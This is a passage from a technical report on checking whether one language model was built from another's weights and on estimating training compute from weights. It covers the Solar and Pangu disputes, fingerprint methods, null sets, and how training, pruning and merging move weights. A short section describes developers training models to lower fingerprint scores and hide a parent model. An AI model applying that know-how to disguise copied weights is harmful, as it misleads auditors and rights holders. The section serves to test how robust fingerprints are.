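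Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published a correction to its first analysis, which had relied on a cosine similarity of 0.99. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* averaged the results over layers, subtracted the means and added two models for comparison: INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
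| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and descendant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Solar | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By cosine, Phi was closer to GLM than Solar was, so a single unrelated model would have been enough to expose the problem.

However, the low correlation doesn't rule out that Solar was copied. If a developer copied a model and reordered the coordinates of its residual stream, the gains would be reordered too. Their cosine with the original gains would stay high, but their correlation would fall to about zero, as in the table. Reordering alone can't explain why Solar's gains average 0.3 to 0.4 while GLM's average about 1. But a developer could also have moved part of each gain into the neighbouring matrices. Sionic AI rightly concludes that the gains, which make up less than 0.0002% of the model, can't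 settle the question.

Training records did more to settle the dispute. Digital Today reported that Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials on 2 January. Ko then wrote that the two models' token embeddings also had nearly the same distribution, but Asia Business Daily quotes him attributing this to their similar architecture and training code. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute had ended by 6 January with a public apology and technical verification.

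### The Pangu correlation

An earlier dispute ended less clearly. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Upcycling converts an ordinary model to this design by copying its MLP weights into the experts and training further.

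*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the standard deviation of the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer. This gives four curves for each model, showing how the spread of the weights changes with depth. For Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B, the correlations between corresponding curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9.

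The match stands out, but its correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it seems. Smooth curves correlate easily. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the standard p-value, which assumes independent points, would be too low.

The set of comparison models was also narrow. Of the 13 that Yoon and colleagues list besides Pangu, nine are Qwen models, and one of the three Llama models is a fine-tuned version of another. That leaves three separately pretrained models outside the Qwen family.

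Yoon and colleagues showed that known descendants, including one upcycled model, keep their parents' curves. But they also cite the similarity between Pangu and Qwen as proof that their fingerprint survives 13 trillion tokens of further training. That argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu descends from Qwen.

A shared training recipe could produce similar curves without any shared weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested this method on more model pairs. Many independent pairs scored high, and scores for independent pairs overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. The paper's own measure, Trace, separates these groups better. It replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For weights that average close to zero, the two are proportional, so the methods should give nearly the same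 correlation on attention matrices. Trace also covers the MLP matrices, which may explain its advantage.

Chen and colleagues want a test that gives models from the same series a higher score than independent ones. They criticize a rival method, AWM, for scoring both groups equally low. But an examiner who needs to know whether one model inherited another's weights should prefer a test that doesn't respond to a shared training recipe.

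Huawei's research lab denied the accusation on 5 July 2025, saying that Pangu was not based on "incremental training" of other companies' models (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Reusing code doesn't imply reusing weights, and it could explain why Huawei's code contained a Qwen copyright notice, which the accusers had also cited (zhangxinyue, 2025).

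Better tests now exist, and outsiders can run them because both models' weights are public. The gate–up test could compare each of Pangu's experts with Qwen's MLP blocks, even if their widths differ. Zhang and Goldstein's method could align the two models using the tokens they share, then compare their attention matrices. A match with an extremely low p-value would be very hard to explain by a shared recipe. A failure to match would help Huawei less. Zhu and colleagues linked the mathematics model Llemma to Llama 2, but 13 trillion tokens is more than 15 times as much further training as Llemma had. Huawei could also release logs and checkpoints, as Upstage did.

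### Why unrelated models have similar activations

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, avoid comparing weights and instead compare activations, the values inside a model as it runs. The method has three steps:

1. Give both models the same 200 questions, and record the residual stream at the last token after layer 18.
2. For each model, calculate the dot product of the recorded vectors for every pair of questions. This gives a 200-by-200 table showing which questions the model represents similarly. Then centre the table so that every row and column averages zero.
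3. Calculate the cosine between the two models' tables. This score is called *centered kernel alignment* (CKA).

CKA can compare models of different widths, and reordering or rotating the residual stream doesn't affect it because neither changes the dot products. In the REEF experiments, Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.96 with its descendants and 0.24 with unrelated models.

However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of random numbers. The test used 200 samples, as REEF does, and 8,192-dimensional vectors.

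The cause is the diagonal of each table, which holds every sample's dot product with itself. For random vectors with d dimensions, these entries are about d, while the others are typically about √d in size. The diagonal therefore dominates both tables and makes them look alike. With n samples, the squared diagonal entries add up to about nd² and the squares of all the others to about n²d, so the CKA is roughly d/(d + n). For d = 8,192 and n = 200, this gives 0.976. With a corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal, the score falls to 0.001.

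But trained models remain similar after the correction. Tang and colleagues compared seven models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, then replaced all their weights with random numbers and compared them again.

| Data compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Unrelated random numbers, original formula | 0.976 |
| Unrelated random numbers, corrected formula | 0.001 |
| Seven models with random weights, corrected formula | 0.46 on average |
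| The same models after training, corrected formula | 0.61 to 0.80, 0.69 on average |

Part of the similarity therefore exists before training, and training adds more, probably because models trained on similar text learn to treat the same questions as alike. In a separate test using REEF's settings and the corrected formula, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version.

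The low scores in the REEF paper all came from comparisons with Llama-2-7B, so they don't necessarily contradict these results. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) also reports fairly low CKA between Llama 2's chat version and two unrelated models (0.37 and 0.42). But it reports 0.91 between ChatGLM2-6B and the unrelated LLaMA3-8B, and only 0.32 between Mistral-7B and its descendant SOLAR-10.7B. A threshold that worked for Llama 2 would have misclassified both pairs.

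Activations can also match because someone trained them to. In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) replaced a network's parts with new ones of a different design, training each new part to match the original activations. High CKA therefore doesn't prove that a model inherited weights.

### Three replacements for REEF

Three newer methods try to measure something more specific to each model.

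*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's attention changes when one word in a prompt changes, such as "never" to "always" in a sentence about whether parallel lines intersect. For each of 60 prompt pairs, it subtracts one attention pattern from the other in every head, keeps the three largest singular values of the difference, and compares models by CKA. The paper reports similarities above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. The separation was less clear in the full test of 36 descendants of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. At a threshold of 0.25, the method found every descendant, but only 82% of the models it flagged were descendants, which means 8 of the 33 unrelated models scored at least 0.25. The AUROC was 0.988, barely above REEF's 0.987 in the same test.

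*FNF* looks for groups of neurons that become active together. It finds 64 groups in each model, tracks their activity through ten passages of text, and calculates the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other. The final score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations. Fine-tuned versions of the same model scored between 0.60 and 0.96, and models from different families scored between 0.17 and 0.38. Mistral-7B scored 0.57 against SOLAR, which contains Mistral's weights. Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher, 0.58, against Qwen1.5-7B from the previous generation. Liu and colleagues treat both results as successes because they want to detect model families, but the Qwen score could lead an examiner to falsely accuse a developer of reusing weights.

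*TrFP*, Tang and colleagues' own method, measures how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. For each of 200 texts, it records how large each layer's update is relative to the current vector, how that ratio differs from the previous layer's, and how far the vector has moved from its starting point. It then subtracts each layer's average over all the texts, which removes patterns common to all inputs, much as subtracting the mean did for the gains. All three measurements depend only on lengths, so rotating the stream doesn't change them.

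Tang and colleagues tested TrFP and several older methods on seven groups of eight models, using a threshold of 0.5 for all of them.

| Method | Average score of unrelated pairs | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.728 | 0% | 100% |
| AttnDiff | 0.751 | 28.6% | 100% |
| HuRef's invariant terms | 0.003 | 100% | 93.9% |
| TrFP | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

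The threshold used in this comparison puts AttnDiff at a disadvantage. Its related pairs averaged 0.988, so a higher threshold would probably have rejected many more unrelated pairs. But its unrelated pairs scored far above the 0.22 reported in the original paper, so an examiner who used a threshold from that paper would have made many false accusations.

The same method applied to the same models can give different scores. Using HuRef's terms, the AttnDiff paper reports a similarity of 0.51 between Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama, while Tang and colleagues report 0.02. A threshold is therefore valid only for a particular implementation, including its choice of tokens, layers and test texts.

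Keeping the test texts secret helps against deliberate evasion. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to lower their TrFP scores. The scores fell towards −1 on the texts used for the fine-tuning, but stayed above 0.5 on a separate private set.

### How to build a null set

The effective size of a null set depends on how many independently trained models it contains. If Llama happens to resemble Mistral, Llama's fine-tuned versions will resemble Mistral's too, and comparing all of them only repeats the coincidence. The TrFP experiment had 672 unrelated pairs but only seven groups of related models, so each source model had at most six independent comparisons. If none of six independent models produces a false match, the false-match rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level.

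Wu, Zhao and Chen (*TokenPrint*, 2026) handle this dependence more carefully. Their 32 models form 496 pairs, but they sort the models into 11 lineage groups. To test whether models in the same group are more similar than others, they repeatedly shuffle the group labels among the models, not among the pairs, and recalculate the difference, which keeps all the scores involving a given model together. They also leave out one group at a time to check whether the result depends on it.

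The number of independent models also limits the p-value. If a suspect scores higher than all n null models, its p-value is 1/(n + 1), however large the gap. With the three models from outside the Qwen family, HonestAGI could not have got below 0.25. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 independent models, and 0.01 takes 99. An examiner can get a smaller p-value by fitting a bell curve to a few scores and extrapolating, but the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. The order test doesn't have this limit because it needs no other trained models.

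A null set should include models that resemble the suspect for innocent reasons, such as models with the same architecture, training code or data but separate initializations. Wu and colleagues' fingerprint measures how much models' most likely next tokens overlap. Pairs trained on identical data without shared weights had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their parents, and 0.22 for pairs with no documented relationship. A null set containing only pairs with no documented relationship would have made an independent developer who used the same data appear to have copied weights.

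The examiner also has to run the null models through the full search that produced the suspect's score. FNF picks the highest of 4,096 correlations, so each null score must be the highest of 4,096 as well. If an accuser compared a suspect with 50 possible parents and reported the closest, the examiner should compare each null model with the same 50 and record its closest match.

Investigators should also run the test on known descendants to check that it can detect a real relationship. Those descendants should have been changed about as much as the suspect allegedly was. INTELLECT-3 was a good choice for checking the claim that Solar was a lightly modified GLM, but detecting a lightly fine-tuned model would be weak evidence that the test works for Pangu, which allegedly went through further training on trillions of tokens.

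## How far further training moves the weights

A test that detects a lightly fine-tuned copy may miss one trained on hundreds of billions more tokens. An examiner therefore needs to know how far each kind of training moves the weights. In short runs, the optimizer limits how far they can move.

### The distance Adam can cover

Adam and its variant AdamW keep two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Each step is the learning rate times the ratio of the first average to the square root of the second. If the gradient stays constant, the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by the learning rate. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the first average shrinks and the weight moves less. The ratio rises well above 1 only when gradients suddenly grow, because the average of squares reacts more slowly.

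Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that a step can't exceed 1.41 times the learning rate with the settings used for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, or 10 times with PyTorch's default settings. When they designed gradients to approach the limit of 10, the largest step was 6.57 times the learning rate, and steps then shrank back towards the learning rate.

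Suppose a developer fine-tunes for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. A weight that moved by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step would end up 0.01 from where it started. If the steps had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the weight would typically end up 0.00001 × √1,000, or about 0.0003, from where it started. Miahi and Belilovsky found an average weight size of 0.012 to 0.022 in five open models. A typical weight of 0.02 would therefore change by about 1.6% if the signs were random, and by at most 50%.

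AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. With a common setting of 0.1, the total shrinkage over the run is only 0.1%.

Let r be the length of the change in the weights divided by the length of the original weight vector. A change with no preferred direction is almost at right angles to the original vector, so the cosine between the old and new weights is about 1/√(1 + r²). If r is below 1, a developer who chose the direction to minimize the cosine could lower it to √(1 − r²).

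| Size of change (r) | Cosine if undirected | Lowest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −1 |
| 819 | 0.0012 | −1 |

So a run like this can't bring the cosine below about 0.87, whatever the developer trains for, or below 0.71 if every step reached the 1.41 limit. The PyTorch limit of 10 gives no useful lower bound, but steps would stay near that limit only if the gradients kept growing throughout the run.

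### How much noise would hide a parent

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. If the entries of two unrelated matrices are independent and average zero, their cosine similarity is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√16.8 million, or 1/4,096. An examiner might require a cosine similarity five standard deviations above 0, or 0.0012, which two such matrices would exceed by chance about 3 times in 10 million.

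For large r, the cosine is close to 1/r. Random noise would therefore have to be 4,096/5, or about 800, times the size of the weights to bring the match below the examiner's threshold. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a change that large would take 1.6 million steps in one direction, or 2.7 trillion steps with random signs. The model would be useless long before then. In Zhang and Goldstein's test, noise only as large as the embeddings reduced Qwen3-0.6B almost to guessing.

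This calculation assumes that the two models' coordinates are aligned. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled the hidden units of one MLP block in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the block's cosine similarity to the same block in the instruction-tuned version fell from 1.000 to 0.002.

The formula also assumes, too optimistically, that unrelated matrices have nothing in common. Thakur and Khoury measured a plain weight cosine of 0.09 between LLaMA-2 7B and the unrelated OpenLLaMA, and 0.16 between LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral 7B. With a threshold just above 0.16, noise about six times the size of the weights would hide a parent. A model is unlikely to remain usable after that much noise either, but the examiner should take the threshold from a null set, not the formula.

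The third assumption is that nobody changed the weights to hide the parent model. Deliberate changes can hide it while moving the weights much less, as the last part of this section explains.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it on example answers, and often also by *reinforcement learning* (RL), which rewards the model for producing good answers. Wang compared base and instruction-tuned versions of eight models. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) measured supervised fine-tuning alone. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared RL with *mid-training*, a stage of further pretraining on selected data, in this case about 27 billion tokens.

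| Further training | Models | Change relative to the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| RL (Runwal and colleagues) | Granite-3.3 8B, Nemotron-H 8B | 0.03% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*) | One model with 28 layers, two training methods | 0.5% and 0.6% |
| Base to instruction-tuned (Wang) | Eight models, 0.5 to 8 billion weights | 0.6% to 15.6% |
| Mid-training (Runwal and colleagues) | Granite-3.3 8B, Nemotron-H 8B | 18% and 11% |

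In Wang's eight pairs, instruction tuning changed nearly every tensor (a block of weights stored together) but left the average cosine similarity at 0.99 or higher in every layer. Only 2 of the 339 tensors in Qwen2.5-7B remained identical, so comparing hashes would have found almost no matches. Some older releases changed more. The first Gemma 2B changed by 61%, compared with 5% for its successor. If the 61% change was in a random direction, the cosine similarity would still be about 0.85.

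How far the weights move doesn't show how much a model's behaviour has changed. Of the two methods in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, the one that moved the weights further changed the model's internal states by 28%, while the other changed them by 87%.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix it modifies. The developer can later add the product of the two to the original matrix. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL with LoRA moved a 32-billion-weight model's weights about a seventh as far as full training moved a 14-billion-weight model's. The ratio is only a rough guide because the models differ in size.

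LoRA can leave two further clues. In that experiment, it didn't change the embeddings, the normalization gains or the final scoring matrix, so an examiner would find exact matches there. Also, subtracting the parent's weights from the suspect's leaves a matrix whose rank, the number of independent directions it contains, is no higher than the adapter's, apart from rounding. The adapter's rank is often 8 or 16, out of a possible several thousand. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that after full RL training, the differences had over 99% of the maximum rank. An examiner with the parent's weights may therefore be able to check a declaration about the training procedure as well as one about ancestry.

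### Why many weights stay identical after RL

Mukherjee and colleagues found that 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of weights were unchanged from the parent model after more than 8,000 steps.

Much of this comes from rounding. Developers usually store and run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a weight of 0.01 usually has to move by about 0.00004, or 13 times a typical RL step, before its rounded value changes. During training, a more precise copy of the weights accumulates the small steps. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), nearly all the precise weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B changed at each update, but only 0.6% of the rounded ones did. *The Path Not Taken*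 (2025) argues that rounding makes this pattern more visible but doesn't determine which weights RL favours.

Not every RL run leaves so many weights unchanged. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that about 98% of weights changed in every version of Qwen3-14B it examined, and that RL moved the weights about as far in total as one of the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that RL moved the weights of Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B substantially less than supervised fine-tuning did. It measured movement as the total absolute change divided by the combined size of the weights before and after training.

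When most weights stay the same, an examiner can count exact matches. If two unrelated matrices have normally distributed weights of similar size, about 1 BF16 value in 1,000 would match by chance, so a match rate of 70% would be overwhelming evidence of ancestry. The count is easy to defeat, though, because reordering the units or adding a little noise removes most of the matches.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that the singular values of weight matrices were nearly indistinguishable before and after both supervised fine-tuning and RL. Most of the change to each matrix was a slight rotation of the directions it stretches. This favours spectral fingerprints such as GhostSpec and SELF, although they use products of matrices and the experiment measured individual ones.

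### Continued pretraining

Training on hundreds of billions more tokens can move the weights much further. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AttnDiff, calculated the plain weight cosine between Llama-2-7B and six of its descendants.

| Descendant | Further training tokens | Cosine with Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance-7B | 5 million | 0.998 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.999 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.997 |
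| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.939 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.530 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.505 |

Tang and colleagues repeated these comparisons, and each of their values was within 0.012 of the original. Adding random noise 1.6 times the size of the weights would produce the same cosine as CodeLlama's. That cosine is still more than three times the 0.16 found between unrelated models, and the order test linked even Llemma to Llama 2.

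Weight decay, which hardly matters in a short run, may explain part of the drop. At an average learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes 0.001% of every weight. Over 100,000 steps, decay alone would shrink each weight to 37% of its original value. Gradients counteract this for weights that still help lower the loss.

Wang found cosines of 0.53 to 0.75 between Qwen2.5 base models and the Coder and Math models developed from them. Wang calls these models "independently trained" in the abstract, but later explains that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started from the base model's weights. An examiner who knew only the typical scores for instruction tuning could also mistake a real descendant for an independently trained model.

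One model can descend from another even if blending their weights produces a model that performs much worse. Wang mixed each base model's weights with its descendant's in different proportions. For four instruction-tuned models, the loss changed smoothly between the two. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, some mixtures had a loss 6.7 to 7.8 nats higher than the descendant's. A rise of 7 nats means that the mixture typically gives the correct next token about a thousandth of the probability the descendant gives it.

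Fingerprints based on products of matrices lose similarity faster than the individual matrices do. If two matrices each have a cosine similarity of 0.53 with their originals and the rest of the change is random, their product has a similarity of about 0.53², or 0.28, with the original product. This roughly fits the centered signature score of 0.336 that Thakur and Khoury reported for CodeLlama. The product can still be the better test, because unrelated models score much closer to zero on it.

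### Pruning, quantization and merging

*Unstructured pruning* sets individual weights to zero and leaves the others in place. Small weights contribute little to a cosine, so removing the smallest half of a normally distributed set leaves a cosine of 0.96. Zhang and colleagues measured cosines of 0.956 to 0.962 for three pruned versions of Llama-2-7B. Heavier pruning removes more of the evidence. Thakur and Khoury's centered score fell to 0.58 in small MLPs with 85% of the weights removed, while unrelated networks scored up to 0.20.

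*Structured pruning* removes whole units or layers, so the remaining weights no longer line up with those of the original model. Tang and colleagues measured a plain cosine of at most 0.03 between Llama-2-7B and the Sheared-LLaMA models cut from it. HuRef's terms scored 0.29 to 0.57, and TrFP, which compares activations, scored at least 0.88. To compare weights, an examiner first has to match the surviving units and layers to the originals, as researchers did for Llama-3.2-1B.

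Quantization moves weights less than pruning does. Rounding normally distributed weights to 16 evenly spaced levels within three standard deviations of zero adds an error of about 12%, and the rounded weights have a cosine of 0.99 with the originals. In Thakur and Khoury's small GPT-2 models, 8-bit and 6-bit versions had a centered score of 0.999. The file format can be a bigger obstacle than the rounding. Tang and colleagues left quantized models out of their plain weight comparison because the stored numbers were incompatible, so an examiner should first convert them back to ordinary numbers.

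A model merged by directly averaging weights stays strongly similar to each parent. An equal average of two unrelated models of similar size has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. Most merges combine related models, however, which makes their scores harder to interpret. EvoLLM-JP-7B had a cosine of 0.999 with each of its three parents, which all descend from Mistral-7B. These scores show common ancestry but not how much each parent contributed.

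FuseLLM-7B combines models through their outputs. It started from Llama-2-7B and also learned from the output probabilities of OpenLLaMA and MPT. The cosine similarity between its weights and those of Llama-2-7B was 0.9997, compared with 0.02 for OpenLLaMA and 0.00 for MPT, so comparing weights identifies only the model it started from.

### Training aimed at lowering a score

A developer who knows which measurement the examiner will use can train the model to lower it, though it is difficult to keep the model useful while doing so. Under the idealized calculation, noise has to be hundreds of times larger than the weights to hide a parent, but a directed change about as large as the weights can bring the cosine between the parent's weights and the new ones to zero. At a learning rate of 0.00001, weights of 0.02 could move that far in 2,000 steps if every step went in the right direction.

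The completeness theorems for simpler networks suggest why there is a trade-off. If networks that compute exactly the same function are connected only by the known transformations, their invariants are equal, so lowering an invariant score must change the function. The theorems don't show how much the function has to change, which is what matters in practice. Researchers who develop fingerprints have tested this on their own methods.

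Thakur and Khoury's result is the least reassuring. They trained small MLP networks, with layers only 64 units wide, to lower the centered signature score while preserving their outputs. Lowering the score to 0.084, the level of an unrelated network, raised the loss by only 1.5%. Lowering it clearly below that level raised the loss by 12%. When they made no attempt to preserve the outputs, the loss rose more than fiftyfold. Unrelated large language models score much closer to zero, so a developer would have to remove more of the match, but the experiment doesn't show how much this would raise the loss.

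If a fingerprint uses test texts, the result depends on whether the developer knows them. Zhang and colleagues trained a Gemma-2 model for 96 steps to lower its AttnDiff score. On some of the prompts used in training, the score fell from 0.992 to 0.738, about the average that Tang and colleagues later found for unrelated models. On new prompts it stayed at 0.988 or higher. The model's perplexity was 10% to 20% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning of the same length.

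Tang and colleagues ran a longer test of TrFP, with 1,000 steps, and the score on private texts stayed above their threshold. As they put more emphasis on evasion, that score soon stopped falling, but the damage to the model kept growing. In Falcon3-7B, doubling the emphasis from the second-highest setting lowered the score only slightly more and made performance substantially worse.

These experiments used small training budgets, and each targeted a single fingerprint. They don't establish how well the fingerprints would resist a determined effort, because a developer with more computing power might find a better compromise. But an examiner can also use measurements that the developer didn't target. The runs against AttnDiff and TrFP both used LoRA, which usually moves the weights only slightly, so comparing the aligned weights directly would probably still have identified the parent. To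 defeat that comparison too, the developer would have to replace most of what the weights inherited, and training a fresh model on the old one's outputs may then be simpler.

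## What the weights say about the amount of training

The tests described so far compare two models. In a dispute about a limit on computation, the examiner may have only one model and needs to know how much training it had. No published method recovers the training computation of a frontier-scale model from its weights alone. Large-scale estimates rely on documents instead. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) multiplies each model's number of weights by its training tokens, and takes the details of training from model cards, repositories and papers.

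Weights contain signs of how long training lasted, but most of these signs stop changing early in a long run or depend as much on the developer's settings as on the number of steps.

### Why weights stop growing

Under AdamW, gradient updates tend to make weights larger and weight decay shrinks them. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) calculates where the two balance if the updates behave like random noise. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step adds about η² to the average squared weight and removes a fraction 2ηλ of it. These cancel when the average squared weight is η/(2λ), so a typical weight settles at √(η/(2λ)), whatever its initial size.

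The table applies their formula to weights that start at 0.02, with a constant learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 4 million tokens per step.

| Steps | Tokens | Typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 5,000 | 20 billion | 0.0262 |
| 20,000 | 80 billion | 0.0342 |
| 50,000 | 200 billion | 0.0380 |
| 100,000 | 400 billion | 0.0387 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 trillion | 0.0387 |

After 400 billion tokens, the typical weight grows by less than 0.1%, however long training continues. A model with 7 billion weights reaches the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens, so an examiner would learn nothing about the last 98% of that run from the size of its weights.

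Developers change the learning rate during training, and the size of the weights changes with it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tracked the query, key and value matrices of a model with 1.2 billion weights. The matrices grew quickly while the learning rate rose, then shrank as it fell. They also compared two runs, one with twice the learning rate and half the weight decay of the other. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the query and key matrices they measured were about twice as large in the run with the higher learning rate. An examiner who took larger weights as a sign of longer training would have misjudged these two runs.

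The noise model may also be incomplete. In Kosson and colleagues' account, the part of each update at right angles to the weights drives their growth. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that this part contributes little to weight size in transformers like Llama 3.

### Heavy tails in the singular values

Another sign is the spread of a matrix's singular values. In a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with entries of typical size 0.02, nearly all singular values lie between 0 and 2.56. Training pushes some past this limit, and eventually they can form a *heavy tail*, in which very large values are rare but much more common than in a random matrix. Researchers usually describe the tail by an exponent α, fitted to the squared singular values, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 3, squared values twice as large are about eight times rarer.

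*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes a sequence of stages, from a random-looking spectrum, through a few outlying values, to a full heavy tail. If every model went through these stages at the same pace, the spectrum would show how much a model had been trained.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) found that one measure of the tail increased during training in two Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. In image classifiers, the same measure stayed mostly fixed. *Diffract* (2026) found that a heavy tail had already formed after 20 billion tokens of pretraining, less than a thousandth of the 24 trillion in the example above. With more training, the spectrum fitted the heavy-tailed formula less well. The overall size of the matrices peaked at around 100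 billion tokens and then fell, so a given size could indicate an early or a late point in training.

The learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ) also affect singular values. In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama-style models with different settings until the weights had settled. The singular values grew in proportion to √(η/λ), while the shape of the spectrum hardly changed. The shape is therefore a better candidate than the size for estimating how long a model was trained, though nobody has calibrated it against training length for large models.

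### Twelve models compared

*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) analyzes individual weights instead of singular values. For each matrix, Ding ignored the signs of the weights, discarded the largest and smallest 10%, and fitted a Weibull distribution to the rest. The fit gives a scale, which measures how large the weights are, and a shape, k, which falls as the weights become more unequal in size. Weights initialized from a normal distribution have a k of about 1.20.

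The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights, trained on 300 billion to 36 trillion tokens. Despite this 120-fold difference in training tokens, the median k of every model's MLP matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204, almost the same as at initialization. Where Ding could compare a model with its own starting weights, training had greatly changed the direction of these matrices but hardly affected their shape.

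The query and key matrices did change, but the size of the change did not track the amount of training. In OLMo-1 and OLMo-2, which have separate keys for every attention head, the median k fell to between 0.76 and 0.99. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which share keys between heads, it was between 1.10 and 1.16. Qwen3-8B had about 36 trillion training tokens and OLMo-1 had 2.5 trillion, so an examiner who used k to estimate the amount of training would rank them in the wrong order. Ding points out that these models also differ in other ways, so the shared keys may not be the cause.

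Five Pythia models can be compared more closely because all were trained for 143,000 steps on 300 billion tokens. Each stores its query, key and value weights as one matrix, and the k of that matrix ended at 1.05 in the smallest model and 1.18 in the largest. The largest model used about 100 times as much computation but moved less from its starting shape. The change roughly followed the product of the number of steps, the learning rate and the weight decay, which was 1.43 for the smallest model and 0.17 for the largest.

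The scale is also hard to interpret. All six models in the next table have the same published peak learning rate (0.0003) and weight decay (0.1).

| Model | Training tokens | Average scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Not disclosed | 0.0026 |
| OLMo-1-7B | 2.5 trillion | 0.0032 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Over 15 trillion | 0.0097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 18 trillion | 0.0138 |
| OLMo-2-7B | About 4 trillion | 0.0167 |
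| Qwen2.5-14B | Up to 18 trillion | 0.0171 |

OLMo-2 had less than twice as many training tokens as OLMo-1, but its scale is five times as large. Its scale is also larger than LLaMA-3's, although LLaMA-3 had almost four times as many tokens as OLMo-2. Ding suggests that initialization, normalization and data could all contribute to these differences, and warns that the published settings may not match those at the end of training.

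### Running averages and step counters

Some files record the amount of training more directly. Many image classifiers use *batch normalization*, which rescales each unit by its mean and variance over a batch and stores running averages of both. In PyTorch, a common programming library, the running variance starts at 1, and by default each step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new batch's variance. If a unit's output hardly varies, its running variance is therefore about 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three.

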